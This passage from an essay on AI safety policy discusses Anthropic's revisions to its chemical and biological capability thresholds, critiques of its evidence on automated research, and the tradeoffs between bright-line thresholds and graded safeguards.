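Anthropic had revised the CB-2 threshold shortly before, on 26 May. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that it narrows the threshold by ignoring other ways a model could help. The objection is plausible because a model that made a capable team much faster without replacing anyone might meet the old threshold but not the new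 one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, so the policy had changed again before the Opus 5.5 verdict.

Numerical thresholds still require judgement. Anthropic checks whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in its pace of development, and concludes that its internal measures show no such doubling for Opus 5.5. This is hard to establish. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because its survey of model use had too few respondents and poorly designed questions. The criticism concerns Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but any later claim about the pace of research has to overcome the same difficulties.

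### Bright lines or graded safeguards

A bright line is a clear rule, fixed in advance, such as "no release above this level without these protections". The rule is hardest to argue away if the developer sets it before anyone knows which model will cross it or how much money a delay will cost. Anthropic says that having to meet its policy's standard for chemical and biological risks led it to develop better safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous content.

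Bright-line thresholds work less well when nobody can measure the capability precisely. A one-point difference in a score can then decide whether strong protections apply, which gives the developer a reason to argue about the score or reword the threshold. gentic.news argues that thresholds for the most extreme capabilities bias the verdict towards "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels. A developer that waits for proof of danger will have this bias, but it can avoid it by consistently acting whenever it cannot rule out danger.

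Graded safeguards become stricter as the estimated risk rises, so a small measurement error has a smaller effect. They can also interfere less with legitimate users. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work that could also help an attacker, such as virology and toxicology. But a developer under commercial pressure can loosen safeguards a little at a time, and each change may look too minor to stop.

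Anthropic has moved some way towards the graded approach. *Section 2*, notes on Anthropic's evaluations, describes the 2026 policy as relying less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk assessments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that some former commitments are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to minimum protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

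Combining a fixed minimum set of safeguards with graded ones above it seems better than using either alone. The minimum prevents a developer from negotiating away every protection, and the graded safeguards let the developer respond before a model reaches the next capability threshold. The developer would also need a rule for changing the thresholds. For example, it could revise them only before testing the next model, and publish how earlier models would have fared under both the old and new thresholds.
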